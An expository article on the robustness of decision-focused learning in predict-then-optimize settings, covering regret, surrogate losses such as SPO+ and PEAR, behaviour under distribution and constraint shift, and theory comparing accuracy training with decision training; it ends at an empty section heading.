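# Robustness of decision-focused models under distribution shift and adversarial data

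## What is decision-focused learning, and what would it mean for it to be robust?

Decision-focused learning (DFL) trains a machine-learning model to make predictions that lead to good decisions, even when some of those predictions are inaccurate. Ordinary training instead rewards the model for accuracy. Both are used in a set-up called predict-then-optimize, in which a model predicts quantities that are not yet known and an optimization problem turns the predictions into a decision. For example, a delivery firm predicts travel times and then picks routes, and an investor predicts returns and then picks a portfolio.

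Hospitals faced the same problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Johnson-Yu, Finocchiaro and colleagues use this example to introduce the subject in *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Predict-Then-Optimize Frameworks*. Beds were short, but a hospital could buy overflow space at extra cost. It had to forecast demand and then choose how many overflow beds to order, perhaps aiming to have enough on 95 per cent of nights.

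Suppose a hospital pays 1 unit for each bed it orders and a penalty of 20 for each patient left without one. This is a version of the newsvendor problem, the textbook case of ordering stock before demand is known. Liu (2026) shows in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* that the best order is enough to cover demand with a probability equal to the shortage penalty minus the unit cost, divided by the shortage penalty. Here that probability is 19/20, so the best order is the 95 per cent quantile of demand. If demand is roughly symmetrical, a hospital that ordered for average demand would run short on about half of all nights, however precisely its model had estimated the average.

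*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* attributes part of the advantage of decision-focused training to its ability to determine, during training, which statistic of an uncertain quantity to model. A pipeline with separate stages must fix that statistic in advance, so someone has to know beforehand that, for example, the 95th percentile is the one to predict.

### Two ways to train the same model

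Most research on decision-focused learning (DFL) concerns problems in which the unknown quantities are costs that multiply the decision. Let c be the list of true costs, such as the travel time on every road in a city, and let x be the decision, such as which roads to take. The total cost is c·x. The feasible region is the set of decisions that satisfy the constraints (the roads must connect the origin to the destination). The model predicts costs ĉ from features such as the weather and the hour. The optimizer then returns x∗(ĉ), the feasible decision that would have the lowest total cost if the prediction were right.

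The two-stage approach trains the predictor for accuracy alone, usually by minimizing the mean squared error (MSE) over n past cases:

MSE = (1/n) · Σ ‖ĉᵢ − cᵢ‖²

An accuracy-trained model is trained without the optimizer, which is used only afterward. This is convenient because existing learning methods and solvers work unchanged, as Tang and Khalil (2022) point out in *PyEPO*, a paper on a software library for decision-focused training.

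DFL puts regret in the place of prediction error. Regret is the extra true cost of the decision made from the prediction:

Regret(ĉ, c) = c·x∗(ĉ) − c·x∗(c)

The first term is the actual cost of the chosen decision, and the second is what the best decision would have cost with perfect knowledge. When the goal is to maximize value, the two terms are swapped. Regret is never negative, and it is zero when the prediction is perfect. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) introduced regret as a training target, under the name SPO loss, in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*.

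Raw regret depends on the units of the problem, so experiments often report normalized regret. Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, write it as total regret over the test cases divided by the total absolute value of the optimal objective:

Normalized regret = Σ [cᵢ·x∗(ĉᵢ) − cᵢ·x∗(cᵢ)] / Σ |cᵢ·x∗(cᵢ)|

For a problem with positive costs, a normalized regret of 5 per cent means the decisions cost 5 per cent more than the best possible ones.

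### Why regret is hard to train on

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the model's parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the loss to have a slope, and regret often has none. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) show why with a two-item example in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a survey with a large benchmark. A knapsack has room for one of two items, whose true values are 2.5 and 3, so the right choice is the second. If the model predicts 2.5 and 2, the optimizer takes the first item, and the regret is 0.5.

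Now raise the second prediction to 2.1, then to 2.2. The forecast is improving, but the optimizer still takes the first item and the regret is still 0.5. The slope is zero and gradient descent has nothing to follow. Once the prediction passes 2.5 the choice flips, and regret drops at a stroke from 0.5 to 0; at the jump itself the slope is undefined. (A prediction of 1.5 and 3, with exactly the same squared error as 2.5 and 2, has no regret at all.)

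The same thing happens in every linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. A linear program always has an optimal solution at one of the finitely many corners of its feasible region, so as the predicted costs vary smoothly, the decision stays at one corner and then jumps to another. Problems with whole-number decisions behave the same way. Regret can also be hard to minimize without gradients. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that the error rate of a yes-or-no classifier is a special case of regret, and minimizing that error rate exactly may be computationally intractable.

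Training therefore usually relies on a surrogate loss, a smoother function that stands in for regret, or on an artificial gradient. The most widely used surrogate is SPO+, which Elmachtoub and Grigas derived as an upper bound on regret:

SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over feasible x of [(c − 2ĉ)·x] + 2ĉ·x∗(c) − c·x∗(c)

SPO+ is convex in the prediction, so any local minimum is also a global one. In the knapsack example, with values counted as negative costs, SPO+ is 1.5 when the model predicts 2 for the second item and 1.3 when it predicts 2.1. SPO+ therefore has a slope where regret is flat. The decision becomes correct at 2.5, but SPO+ keeps falling until it reaches zero at 2.75. Elmachtoub and Grigas also prove that, under mild conditions (including a continuous cost distribution that is symmetric about its mean), the predictor that minimizes expected SPO+ also minimizes expected regret. This result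 assumes full knowledge of the distribution, which a finite training sample does not provide.

Perturbation methods obtain a gradient by adding random noise to the predicted costs, solving the problem for each noisy copy, and averaging the decisions. This average changes smoothly with the prediction. The gradient of the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss is the best decision under the true costs minus this average. Tang and Khalil note that each training step requires solving one optimization problem per noise sample.

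Black-box differentiation solves the problem only twice, once at the predicted costs and once at costs shifted in a direction determined by the loss. It then uses the scaled change in the decision as the gradient. The function behind this gradient is not convex, so training can settle on a poor model even when the predictor is simple.

Differentiable optimization layers compute gradients analytically by differentiating the equations that hold at an optimum (the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions), so the optimizer becomes a layer of the network. The gradients are exact for smooth problems such as convex quadratic programs. For linear programs, practitioners first add a small quadratic term to the objective so that the decision changes continuously with the predictions instead of jumping between corners of the feasible region.

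Another remedy comes from Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022). In *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization*, they sample predictions around each true label, measure the quality of the resulting decisions, and fit a simple convex loss to the results. The model can then be trained on that loss without solving the optimization problem. Two models called "decision-focused" may therefore have been trained with quite different losses, and there is no reason to expect them to react alike when conditions change.

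### What can change after training

Low regret on a test set shows that a model performs well on cases like those it was trained on. Robustness is how well it performs on cases that differ from the training data, and they can differ in several ways.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. For example, the hospital might admit a larger share of elderly patients than in its records, while patients of a given age and condition still need a bed as often as before. As Caunhye, Lu and Martin-Barragan (2026) observe in *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize*, inputs are also often noisy or corrupted when the decision must be made, whereas standard methods assume that the decision maker sees them perfectly.

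The outcomes may change even if the inputs do not. Johnson-Yu and colleagues study this as label drift. In their hospital example, a new viral variant has a different prognosis, so the same admissions lead to a different demand for beds. A large drift can be harmless if it does not change the best decision. Liu describes a choice between a road with a fixed cost and a road with an uncertain one. If the cost of the uncertain road rises by 5 only in conditions where the best plan already avoids it, the data shift a long way by any standard statistical distance, but no optimal decision changes.

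The optimization problem itself can also change after training. A constraint shift changes the feasible region. Lee and colleagues name resource limits, policy updates and risk controls as common causes, and note that most evaluations of DFL still keep the feasible region fixed. An objective shift changes what the decision maker is trying to achieve. If the penalty for a missing bed in the example above fell from 20 to 5, the best order would drop from the 95th percentile of demand to the 80th, even if the patients stayed the same.

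Finally, someone may deliberately tamper with the data. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model, for instance by falsifying the admission figures it reads each evening. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data, so the damage is done before the model makes its first forecast. *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (2023), which benchmarks ten decision-focused methods under two attacks adapted to predict-then-optimize, reports that very little was known about the subject at the time.

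Unlike chance, an attacker chooses the most harmful change available. The distinction between attacks and natural change is not sharp, though, because researchers also use hypothetical adversaries to test robustness to natural change. Johnson-Yu and colleagues let an adversary pick the worst label drift of a limited size, reasoning that a model that copes with the worst drift is robust.

### Degradation and level

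"Robust" can mean two things here, and they can point to opposite conclusions. One is degradation: how much regret rises after a change. The other is level: how much regret remains after it, compared with what another model would have left. Take two models with these invented figures for normalized regret:

| Model | Before the change | After a mild change | After a severe change |
|---|---|---|---|
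| Accuracy-trained | 12% | 14% | 16% |
| Decision-focused | 4% | 9% | 19% |

Under the mild change, the decision-focused model's regret rises from 4 to 9 per cent, while the accuracy-trained model's rises from 12 to 14 per cent. The decision-focused model degrades more in both absolute and relative terms, but it still makes much better decisions. Under the severe change, its larger degradation outweighs its initial advantage, and the accuracy-trained model has both the smaller increase in regret and the lower regret.

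For a hospital choosing between the two models, the level matters most because it determines what the hospital pays. Degradation matters to anyone who relies on a figure measured earlier. A manager who budgeted for 4 per cent and got 9 has a problem, even if the alternative would have been worse. But degradation alone is a poor guide to choosing a model, because a model that ignores its inputs and gives the same forecast every night cannot degrade when someone falsifies those inputs, even if its forecasts are poor.

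Normalized regret is harder to compare before and after a change, because the change can also alter the denominator, which is the value of the best possible decision. Suppose the best possible load of a knapsack is worth 100 and the model's load is worth 94, so normalized regret is 6 per cent. A cut in capacity then lowers the best load to 60 and the model's load to 54. The model's load still falls 6 units short of the best, but its normalized regret has risen to 10 per cent. This problem doesn't arise when comparing two models after the same change, because they share a denominator.

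Published claims of robustness do not always separate the two measures. Lee and colleagues, for example, report in one sentence that their method degrades least among the decision-focused methods tested and that it keeps the lowest regret, but neither finding implies the other.

Robustness matters in practice because a predict-then-optimize system bases decisions on its forecasts. If the system underestimates a hospital's demand for beds, the hospital orders too few. Johnson-Yu and colleagues argue that the effect of label drift on such systems needs to be understood before DFL is used more widely in practice. Retraining can help, but it is slow, and the hospital keeps ordering beds with the old model until it is done. Retraining needs data from after the change, which take time to collect, and decision-focused training takes a lot of computation. In its basic form, as Mandi and colleagues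 explain, it solves the optimization problem for every training case on every pass through the data.

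## Why might training for decisions make a predictor fragile?

Regret depends on a prediction only through the decision it leads to. Training on regret therefore gives no signal about errors that leave the decision unchanged, so those errors can persist. If the optimization problem later changes, they can lead to worse decisions.

Suppose a firm can reach a customer by three routes, whose true costs are 4, 6 and 9. An accurate model and a decision-trained one make these (invented) predictions:

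| | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Regret, all routes open | Regret, route 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 4 | 6 | 9 | – | – |
| Accurate model | 5.2 | 5.0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Decision-trained model | 1 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 3 |

The accurate model's predictions are close for every route, but it predicts that route 2 is slightly cheaper than route 1, so the firm pays 6 instead of 4. The decision-trained model overestimates the cost of route 2 by 14 but still ranks route 1 as the cheapest, so the firm pays 4. If route 1 closes, the accurate model's mistake no longer matters, because route 2 is the cheapest route left. But the decision-trained model predicts a cost of 20 for route 2, which really costs 6, so the firm takes route 3 and pays 9.

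Training worked as intended. With all routes open, any prediction that puts route 1 below the other two has zero regret, so (1, 20, 10) scores as well as the true values. The example is extreme in that it contains a single case. A real model trains on many days, and if route 2 or route 3 is the best choice on some of them, the model learns something from those days about how the two compare.

Liu describes the same thing geometrically. The space of cost predictions divides into cones, one for each corner of the feasible region, and every prediction inside a cone leads to the same decision. Closing a route moves the borders between the cones. Before the closure, the prediction (1, 20, 10) and the true costs lie in the same cone. Afterwards, they lie on opposite sides of the border, which runs where routes 2 and 3 cost the same.

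Regret also ignores scale, because multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number changes no decision. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that if a model predicts zero for every cost, all decisions look equally good, and a definition of regret that counts the best of the tied decisions would give this uninformative forecast a perfect score. They avoid the problem by counting the worst of the tied decisions instead.

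Accuracy gives some protection here, because a small prediction error limits regret in any feasible region. To see why, split regret into two parts:

Regret = (c − ĉ)·(x∗(ĉ) − x∗(c)) + ĉ·(x∗(ĉ) − x∗(c))

The second part is never positive, because x∗(ĉ) is the lowest-cost decision under the predicted costs. Regret is therefore at most the size of the prediction error times the distance between the two decisions. If each route is a list of zeros with a single 1, two different routes are √2 apart. The accurate model's regret cannot exceed about 2.2, whichever routes are open. The same formula gives a limit of about 20 for the decision-trained model, which rules nothing out because the worst route costs only 5 more than the best.

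### Which errors the regret gradient leaves out

Lee and colleagues work out which prediction errors have no effect on training when the decision varies smoothly with the prediction. In their setting, the optimizer minimizes φ(x) + ĉ·x under linear constraints, where φ is a known convex function, such as a penalty for risk. A constraint is active if it holds with equality at the chosen decision, as a budget constraint does when the investor has spent the whole budget. The matrix J has one row of coefficients for each active constraint. The matrix H contains the second derivatives of φ at the decision, which measure how sharply the objective curves in each direction.

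The result rests on three assumptions:

- H is positive definite: the objective curves upward in every direction, so there is only one best decision.
- The active constraints are linearly independent, so none of them repeats what the others already require.
- Every active inequality has a strictly positive multiplier, which means that relaxing it slightly would improve the objective.

Together these guarantee that a small enough change in the prediction leaves the same constraints active. In the two linear benchmarks that Lee and colleagues use, small changes in the predicted costs switched only 0.30 and 0.14 per cent of the constraints between active and inactive.

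The derivation starts from the condition that holds at the chosen decision, where y is the list of multipliers:

∇φ(x∗) + ĉ + Jᵀy = 0

Now change the prediction by a small amount dĉ. The decision moves by dx and the multipliers by dy. The condition must still hold, and the active constraints must still hold with equality:

H dx + Jᵀ dy = −dĉ

J dx = 0

The second equation confines the decision to what can be called feasible directions, those along which the active constraints continue to hold. Solving the two equations for dx gives

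dx = −P_H dĉ, with P_H = H⁻¹ − H⁻¹Jᵀ(JH⁻¹Jᵀ)⁻¹JH⁻¹

By the chain rule, the gradient of regret combines this sensitivity with the slope of the true objective at the chosen decision:

∇Regret = −P_H (∇φ(x∗) + c)

The first condition says that ∇φ(x∗) equals −ĉ − Jᵀy. Substituting this, and writing e for the prediction error ĉ − c, gives

∇Regret = P_H e + P_H Jᵀy = P_H e

The term with y vanishes because P_H Jᵀ is zero, as multiplying it out confirms.

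The gradient of the squared error is e itself, up to a constant factor. Training on regret uses the same error but rescales it by the inverse of the curvature, so that errors count for more where the objective is flat, and then projects the result onto the feasible directions. An error that is a combination of the rows of J is perpendicular to those directions, so P_H maps it to zero. Adding any amount of such an error to the prediction leaves the gradient unchanged, as long as the same constraints stay active.

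For example, suppose an investor must divide a whole budget between two assets, and the objective has curvature λ in every direction. If the investor holds some of each asset, the only active constraint is that the two shares add up to 1. P_H then subtracts the average error from each error and divides by λ, so errors of 4 and 2 become 1/λ and −1/λ, while errors of 4 and 4 both become 0.

Errors that caused no regret can matter once the investor has another option. Suppose two assets have true returns of −1 and −3 per cent, and the model predicts 3 and 1, so both forecasts are 4 percentage points too high. If the investor must buy one of the assets, the model picks the first, which loses less, and regret is 0. If the investor can hold cash instead, the right choice is to buy nothing, but the model still recommends the first asset, and regret is 1 percentage point.

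Even if cash were available during training, following the exact gradient would not correct this forecast. At predicted returns of 3 and 1, the optimizer still puts the whole budget into the first asset, and a slightly lower forecast would not change that. The gradient is therefore zero, even though regret is now 1.

Some prediction errors go undetected in training, however varied the cases are. This can happen because an equality constraint is active in every case, whereas an inequality may be active one day and slack the next. On a road network, for example, a vehicle that enters a junction along the way must also leave it. Adding 5 to the predicted cost of every road out of that junction and subtracting 5 from every road into it changes no comparison between routes, so the error never affects regret.

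The projection removes the error from the training signal but leaves it in the prediction. Lee and colleagues present this filtering as a structural advantage, and their statement that DFL "naturally suppresses such errors" can therefore mislead.

### Linear programs, smoothing and normal injection

A linear program violates the first assumption because its objective has no curvature, so H is zero and has no inverse. Lee and colleagues therefore train with the usual small quadratic term, (λ/2)‖x‖², which makes H equal to λ times the identity matrix.

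Even with smoothing, the gradient is often zero. In the two-asset problem, the smoothed optimizer splits the budget only if the predicted returns differ by less than λ. Otherwise it puts everything into one asset, where the active constraints leave no feasible direction to move in. Veviurko, Boehmer and de Weerdt (2023), in *You Shall Pass*, prove that the difficulty extends to convex problems in general. The decision can move only in directions the active constraints permit, so the gradient misses more of the error as more constraints become active, and training can stall at a poor model. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) confirms this numerically on larger problems, where the gradient of regret was zero whenever the smoothing parameter was below 1.

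Lee and colleagues use their theorem to build a training method called PEAR (Projected Error As Regret-gradient). It solves the problem once at the predicted costs, identifies the active constraints, and computes P_H e from a small system of linear equations with one unknown per active constraint. Unlike a differentiable optimization layer, it doesn't need to differentiate through the solver.

For linear programs PEAR also uses what the paper calls normal injection, which puts back part of what the projection removed. If g is the projected error and n is the normal part, the model trains on

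g + β · (‖g‖/‖n‖) · n

with β usually set to 0.1. The factor ‖g‖/‖n‖ keeps the injected part from dominating. It also means that the injection shrinks along with g, so it can strengthen a weak signal but cannot create one where g is exactly zero.

Lee and colleagues tested both additions on a grid of 40 roads and a knapsack of 100 items. They used a linear model, but the true costs or values were a polynomial of the features. A linear model fits worse as the polynomial's degree rises, a mismatch known as misspecification. At degree 8, the highest they tried, a little injection helped in the knapsack. Normalized regret was 0.48 per cent without it, 0.41 per cent with β at 0.05 and 0.65 per cent with β at 0.5. Injection made almost no difference on the road grid, where regret was 4.22 per cent without it and 4.25 per cent at the usual setting. Smoothing mattered much more on the grid, with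 regret of 9.4 per cent with λ at 0.01, 4.2 per cent at 0.1 and 6.9 per cent at 1. Too little smoothing makes the projection numerically unstable, while too much means the model trains on a noticeably different problem.

### How much cost information a surrogate keeps

Surrogate losses differ in how much information about the true costs they preserve, and exact regret preserves the least. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that a prediction minimizes expected regret whenever it leads to a single best decision and that decision is also best for the average costs. Collecting more data does not narrow the set of predictions that meet this condition.

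SPO+ retains more information about the costs than regret does. In the three-route problem, it penalizes a prediction unless route 1's predicted lead over each rival is at least half its true lead. The prediction (1, 20, 10) clears both margins and has an SPO+ loss of zero, so in a single case SPO+, like regret, does not penalize the error on route 2. When costs vary at random, however, SPO+ is more restrictive. Under the continuity and symmetry conditions mentioned earlier, every route is cheapest some of the time, and the margins then constrain the prediction from all sides. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that expected SPO+ then has a single minimum, at the true average costs. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (2021) proves that a model close to the lowest achievable SPO+ loss is also close to the lowest achievable regret.

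A loss can also do without the true costs altogether. Berden, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues (2025), in *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning for Linear Optimization Problems*, propose one called LAVA, which needs only the decision that turned out to be best. It compares that decision with the neighbouring corners x′ of the feasible region:

LAVA = Σ over neighbours x′ of max(ĉ·x∗(c) − ĉ·x′, −ε)

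Once the best decision beats a neighbour by the margin ε, set to 0.1, a larger lead does not lower LAVA's loss any further. The prediction (1, 20, 10) and the true costs (4, 6, 9) both give the minimum loss of −0.2. The margin is the same whether the true lead is 2 or 2,000, so the loss carries no information about the size of costs. A practical benefit is that LAVA also works with records that show which decision was best but not what the alternatives would have cost.

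Lee and colleagues report both regret and prediction error for several methods on the road grid, where they tested all of them with the same linear model:

| Training method | Regret, degree 2 | Prediction error (MSE), degree 2 | Regret, degree 8 | Prediction error (MSE), degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (MSE) | 0.135% | 0.00 | 15.43% | 4.59 |
| SPO+ | 0.120% | 0.31 | 4.40% | 6.24 |
| Perturbed Fenchel-Young | 0.177% | 1.78 | 5.24% | 5.64 |
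| Black-box differentiation | 0.509% | 0.10 | 14.83% | 5.65 |
| LAVA | 0.104% | 1.16 | 6.19% | 7.89 |
| PEAR | 0.104% | 0.01 | 4.25% | 5.23 |

At degree 2, LAVA and PEAR have the same regret, but LAVA's prediction error is about a hundred times as large. Comparing their regret alone would not reveal that PEAR had learned the road costs almost perfectly. LAVA and the perturbed Fenchel-Young loss have the largest errors at that degree, and they are also the only two methods whose training signal contains the best decision but not the true costs.

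The ranking does not hold for every problem. In the knapsack problem at degree 8, PEAR has a higher prediction error than SPO+ (188 against 141) but lower regret (0.44 against 0.76 per cent). Lee and colleagues suggest that finding the best path requires fairly accurate costs for neighbouring roads, whereas filling a knapsack depends mostly on how the items rank. Prediction error does seem to matter on the grid, where the models with the smallest errors also performed best when the constraints changed.

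### What ignoring harmless errors buys

The same filtering that can make a predictor fragile also gives decision-focused training its advantage. No model predicts perfectly, and as Mandi and colleagues stress, training can minimize error in only one metric. When a model has limited capacity, training for accuracy spreads its errors without regard to their effect on decisions, while decision-focused training moves them to where they do no harm. Mandi and colleagues add that beyond a certain point, reducing prediction error no longer improves decisions and can even make them worse.

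Elmachtoub and Grigas illustrate this with two roads and 20 data points. The cost of each road is a curved function of a single feature, but the model can use only straight lines. The lines fitted by least squares follow the data closely but cross in the wrong place, so the model gives the wrong road over a range of feature values. The lines trained on regret look nothing like the data but lead to no wrong choices on it. Many pairs of lines would do equally well, since they only need to cross between 0.8 and 0.9. The same regret-trained lines are also a best fit under SPO+, so using SPO+ doesn't rule them out. In Liu's example, which has one fixed-cost road and one uncertain one, the least-squares fit also has by far the higher R², the usual measure of fit, but switches roads at a feature value of 4 when the right point is about 1.

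In the degree-8 results on the road grid, the accuracy-trained model has the smallest prediction error of the six models but the highest regret. PEAR predicts less accurately but cuts regret by more than two thirds. *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline* (2018) had already found in several kinds of problem that standard accuracy measures do not reliably indicate how useful a model is for optimization.

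Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024), in *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, go further and call the resulting biases "features, not flaws". They study portfolios that trade expected return against risk. Without constraints, there is nothing to project out, and the regret gradient is the prediction error rescaled by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the assets move together. Their experiments, on American stocks from 2010 to 2024, impose constraints. The decision-trained models overestimated the stocks they bought and underestimated the ones they left out, and these biases persisted throughout the test period. With each stock capped at one fifth of the budget, their portfolios held exactly five stocks, the fewest the cap allowed, at every level of risk aversion, while those of accuracy-trained models held between six and eight on average.

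In the three-route example, which model is better depends on how often route 1 is closed. If it is closed on a fraction p of days, the accurate model's average regret is 2(1 − p) and the decision-trained model's is 3p. The two are equal at p = 0.4, and below that the decision-trained model does better. For a firm whose first route closes one day in ten, the decision-trained model's average regret is 0.3, compared with 1.8 for the accurate model, even though its prediction for route 2 is far off.

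But this argument justifies only errors that a model cannot avoid. If the model could have predicted 4, 6 and 9, then predicting 20 for route 2 had no benefit, and the error remained only because removing it would not have lowered regret. Regret is zero in both cases, so it does not distinguish avoidable errors from unavoidable ones. When a model is flexible enough to match the truth, training for accuracy also has theoretical advantages.

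Adding an accuracy term to the loss is one way to discourage pointless errors. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest combining regret with squared error to avoid strange-looking lines like those in their example. Lee, Bae and Jeon tried such mixtures on two groups of stocks at four levels of risk aversion, and compared the portfolios by Sharpe ratio, a measure of return per unit of risk. A mixture gave the best ratio in six of the eight settings, and regret alone did in the other two. Accuracy alone never gave the best ratio, though it beat regret alone once. The portfolio constraints were the same in training and testing, so the gain from mixing did not depend on a change in them.

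## When does theory favour accuracy training?

Theory favours accuracy training when costs are linear and the model class is well-specified, meaning it contains the true relation between features and costs. Accuracy training then converges to a forecast that is optimal for every feasible region, and it can do so with less data than decision-focused training. Both advantages weaken when the model class is misspecified, as it usually is in practice.

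### One forecast for every feasible region

The forecast in question is the conditional mean, the average cost of each option given the features. Let z stand for the features and μ(z) for the conditional mean of the costs c. The decision maker sees z but not c, so the expected cost of a decision x is

E[c·x | z] = μ(z)·x

This is the objective the optimizer minimizes when the prediction is μ(z), so x∗(μ(z)) has the lowest expected cost of all feasible decisions. This result holds for any feasible region. It also holds however often each input occurs, because a rule that makes the best decision for each z also does best on average over any mix of inputs. The decision maker can account for a known new charge, such as a toll, by adding it to μ(z).

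Minimizing squared error leads to the same forecast, since the mean has the lowest expected squared error for each z. Given enough data, a well-specified model trained for accuracy approaches μ(z) and can be used on a new linear problem without retraining.

Even forecasting the conditional mean, μ(z), leaves some regret. Suppose road A always costs 5, while road B costs 2 or 10 with equal probability, so its mean is 6. A driver who chooses by mean cost always takes A and has an average regret of 1.5, because B would have been 3 cheaper half the time. Always taking B gives an average regret of 2.5. The difference, 1, equals the difference between the roads' mean costs. Liu proves that, in general, a forecast's expected regret exceeds that of the conditional mean by exactly the regret the forecast would have if the mean were the true cost.

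The argument fails if the objective is not linear in the uncertain quantity, as with the hospital that needed the 95th percentile of demand. It also fails for some problems that look linear. If a constraint is uncertain, a plan that fits the average capacity may be infeasible on many days. If the driver will hear a traffic report at the fork between A and B, the expected cost from the fork onwards is 3.5 (2 half the time and 5 otherwise), which can't be calculated from the means of 5 and 6 alone. Liu reports that for some multi-item newsvendor problems, no single forecast of demand leads to the best order.

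A model fails differently when the relation between features and costs changes. The objective is still linear, but the model has learned the old mean. By Liu's identity, its regret is that of decisions made with the old mean and evaluated under the new one.

### How much data each approach needs

With finite data, neither approach finds the best model exactly. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) compares least squares with training on exact regret, using the same class of models for both. The theory assumes bounded costs, a bounded feasible region with flat sides, and a well-specified model class of limited complexity.

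On these assumptions alone, the guarantees for both methods improve at about the same rate, 1/√n for n training cases. A difference appears once the theory limits how often the best decision is nearly tied with the next best. Hu and colleagues require that the probability of an expected-cost gap between 0 and δ be at most proportional to δ^α. A larger α means fewer near-ties, and α = 1 is typical when costs depend linearly on the features. With some technical conditions, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds on expected regret become

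Accuracy training: n^(−(1+α)/2)

Regret training: n^(−(1+α)/(2+α))

When α = 1, the regret rates are 1/n for accuracy training and 1/n^(2/3) for regret training. At those rates, cutting regret to a tenth takes 10 times as much data with accuracy training and about 32 times as much with regret training.

A one-parameter example shows where the difference comes from. The feature z is uniform between −1 and 1, the cost equals z plus standard normal noise, and the decision is a number between −1 and 1 that multiplies the cost. The model predicts the cost as z − θ, so the correct θ is 0. Least squares uses every observation to estimate θ, and its expected regret with n observations is 1/(2n). In regret training, θ matters only through the point where the prediction changes sign. If two neighbouring observations have z = 0.1 and z = 0.2, every θ between them gives the same decisions on the data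 and therefore the same training regret. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 observations, regret fell roughly as n^(−1.02) for least squares and n^(−0.669) for regret training, close to what the theory predicts.

Hu and colleagues then tried more realistic models on a grid of 40 roads, where the true costs were a fifth-degree polynomial of five features. Exact regret training was computationally infeasible, so they used SPO+ instead, which their theorems do not cover. Least squares made better decisions when the model had the correct polynomial terms, while SPO+ did better with a plain linear model, although its regret was sometimes still high. With a flexible kernel model, which can approximate most smooth curves, least squares performed almost as well as it did with the correct terms, and SPO+ lagged behind. Part of this gap may be due to computation, since they had to train the SPO+ kernel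 model approximately on samples above 500.

These results suggest that someone who can use a more flexible model may gain more from doing so than from using a decision-focused loss. But an organization may want a small model, such as a shallow decision tree that staff can read. Such a model is probably misspecified, and regret training converges on the best decisions the model class can produce, while least squares may not.

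### Nonlinear objectives and degrees of misspecification

With a nonlinear objective, the model generally has to describe the whole distribution of outcomes. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways to fit such a model. The accuracy-trained version uses maximum likelihood, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The decision-trained version picks the parameters whose decisions give the best objective value on the data.

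Their results assume smooth expected costs, a unique best decision and a large sample. If the family of distributions is well-specified, the regret of both methods shrinks as 1/n, but maximum likelihood does better in a strong sense: whatever threshold one sets, its regret is no more likely to exceed it. The reason is that near the optimum, regret is approximately

½ (θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ̂ − θ₀)

where θ̂ is the estimate, θ₀ the true parameters and H the curvature of the expected cost. H is the same for both methods, so the one with the smaller estimation error wins. By a classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, that is maximum likelihood. The same ordering holds with constraints and with features.

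Under misspecification, the order reverses. Regret generally levels off above zero no matter how much data is available, and the decision-trained model's regret levels off at or below that of the accuracy-trained model, because its training criterion selects the model in the class that makes the best decisions.

For example, suppose a newsvendor faces normally distributed demand with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, but the model wrongly fixes the standard deviation at 5. Each unit of unmet demand costs 5 and each leftover unit costs 1, so the best order is the 5/6 quantile of demand, about 4.0. Maximum likelihood gives the right mean but an order of 7.8. Decision training gives the right order by setting the mean to −0.9, which is impossible for demand but exactly offsets the inflated standard deviation. If the cost of unmet demand later fell to 1 per unit, the best order would be the median,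 3. The maximum-likelihood model would then give the right order, while the decision-trained model would give an order of zero.

In simulations by Elmachtoub and colleagues with only 10 to 50 observations, accuracy training did better in some cases and decision-focused training in others. The ranking gradually reversed as they moved the assumed spread of demand further from the truth. They caution that a correct model may have too many parameters to estimate reliably, in which case a small, wrong model can make better decisions.

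Two later papers ask how wrong a model has to be before decision training wins. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, expand the regret of each method in powers of the sample size:

Maximum likelihood: κ_A + (noise with mean zero)/√n + G_A/n

Decision training: κ_D + G_D/n

Here κ_A and κ_D are the levels at which regret settles, and G_A and G_D are random terms due to estimation error. κ_D is never larger than κ_A, and only maximum likelihood has the 1/√n term, which makes its regret less predictable. Maximum likelihood can do better only on the last term, and it does so if the model is correct or nearly correct. Suppose κ_A exceeds κ_D by 0.01, and G_A and G_D average 1 and 3. Maximum likelihood then has lower average regret for samples smaller than 200, and decision training does for larger ones.

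Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, compare the size of the model's error with the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√n. Maximum likelihood has the lowest regret when the model's error is much smaller than the sampling error, and decision training has lower regret than maximum likelihood when it is much larger. When the two errors are similar, decision training has less bias and maximum likelihood has less variance, so either can have lower regret. The same model error can therefore be small relative to the sampling error in a sample of 100 and large in a sample of a million. The direction of the model's error also matters, because some errors barely affect the decision.

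In all four comparisons, new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, and the objective and constraints stay fixed after training. Hu and colleagues note, as a practical benefit, that a forecast lets users ask what would happen under other constraints, but they do not test this.

Theory that does cover distribution shift tends not to compare accuracy training with decision training. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess loss of a model trained in one environment and used in another. For ordinary training, the bound grows in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the environments, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. An example in the paper shows that this linear growth is unavoidable in general. The bound takes the training loss as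 given, so it doesn't rank the two approaches.

### A treatment decision under two kinds of shift

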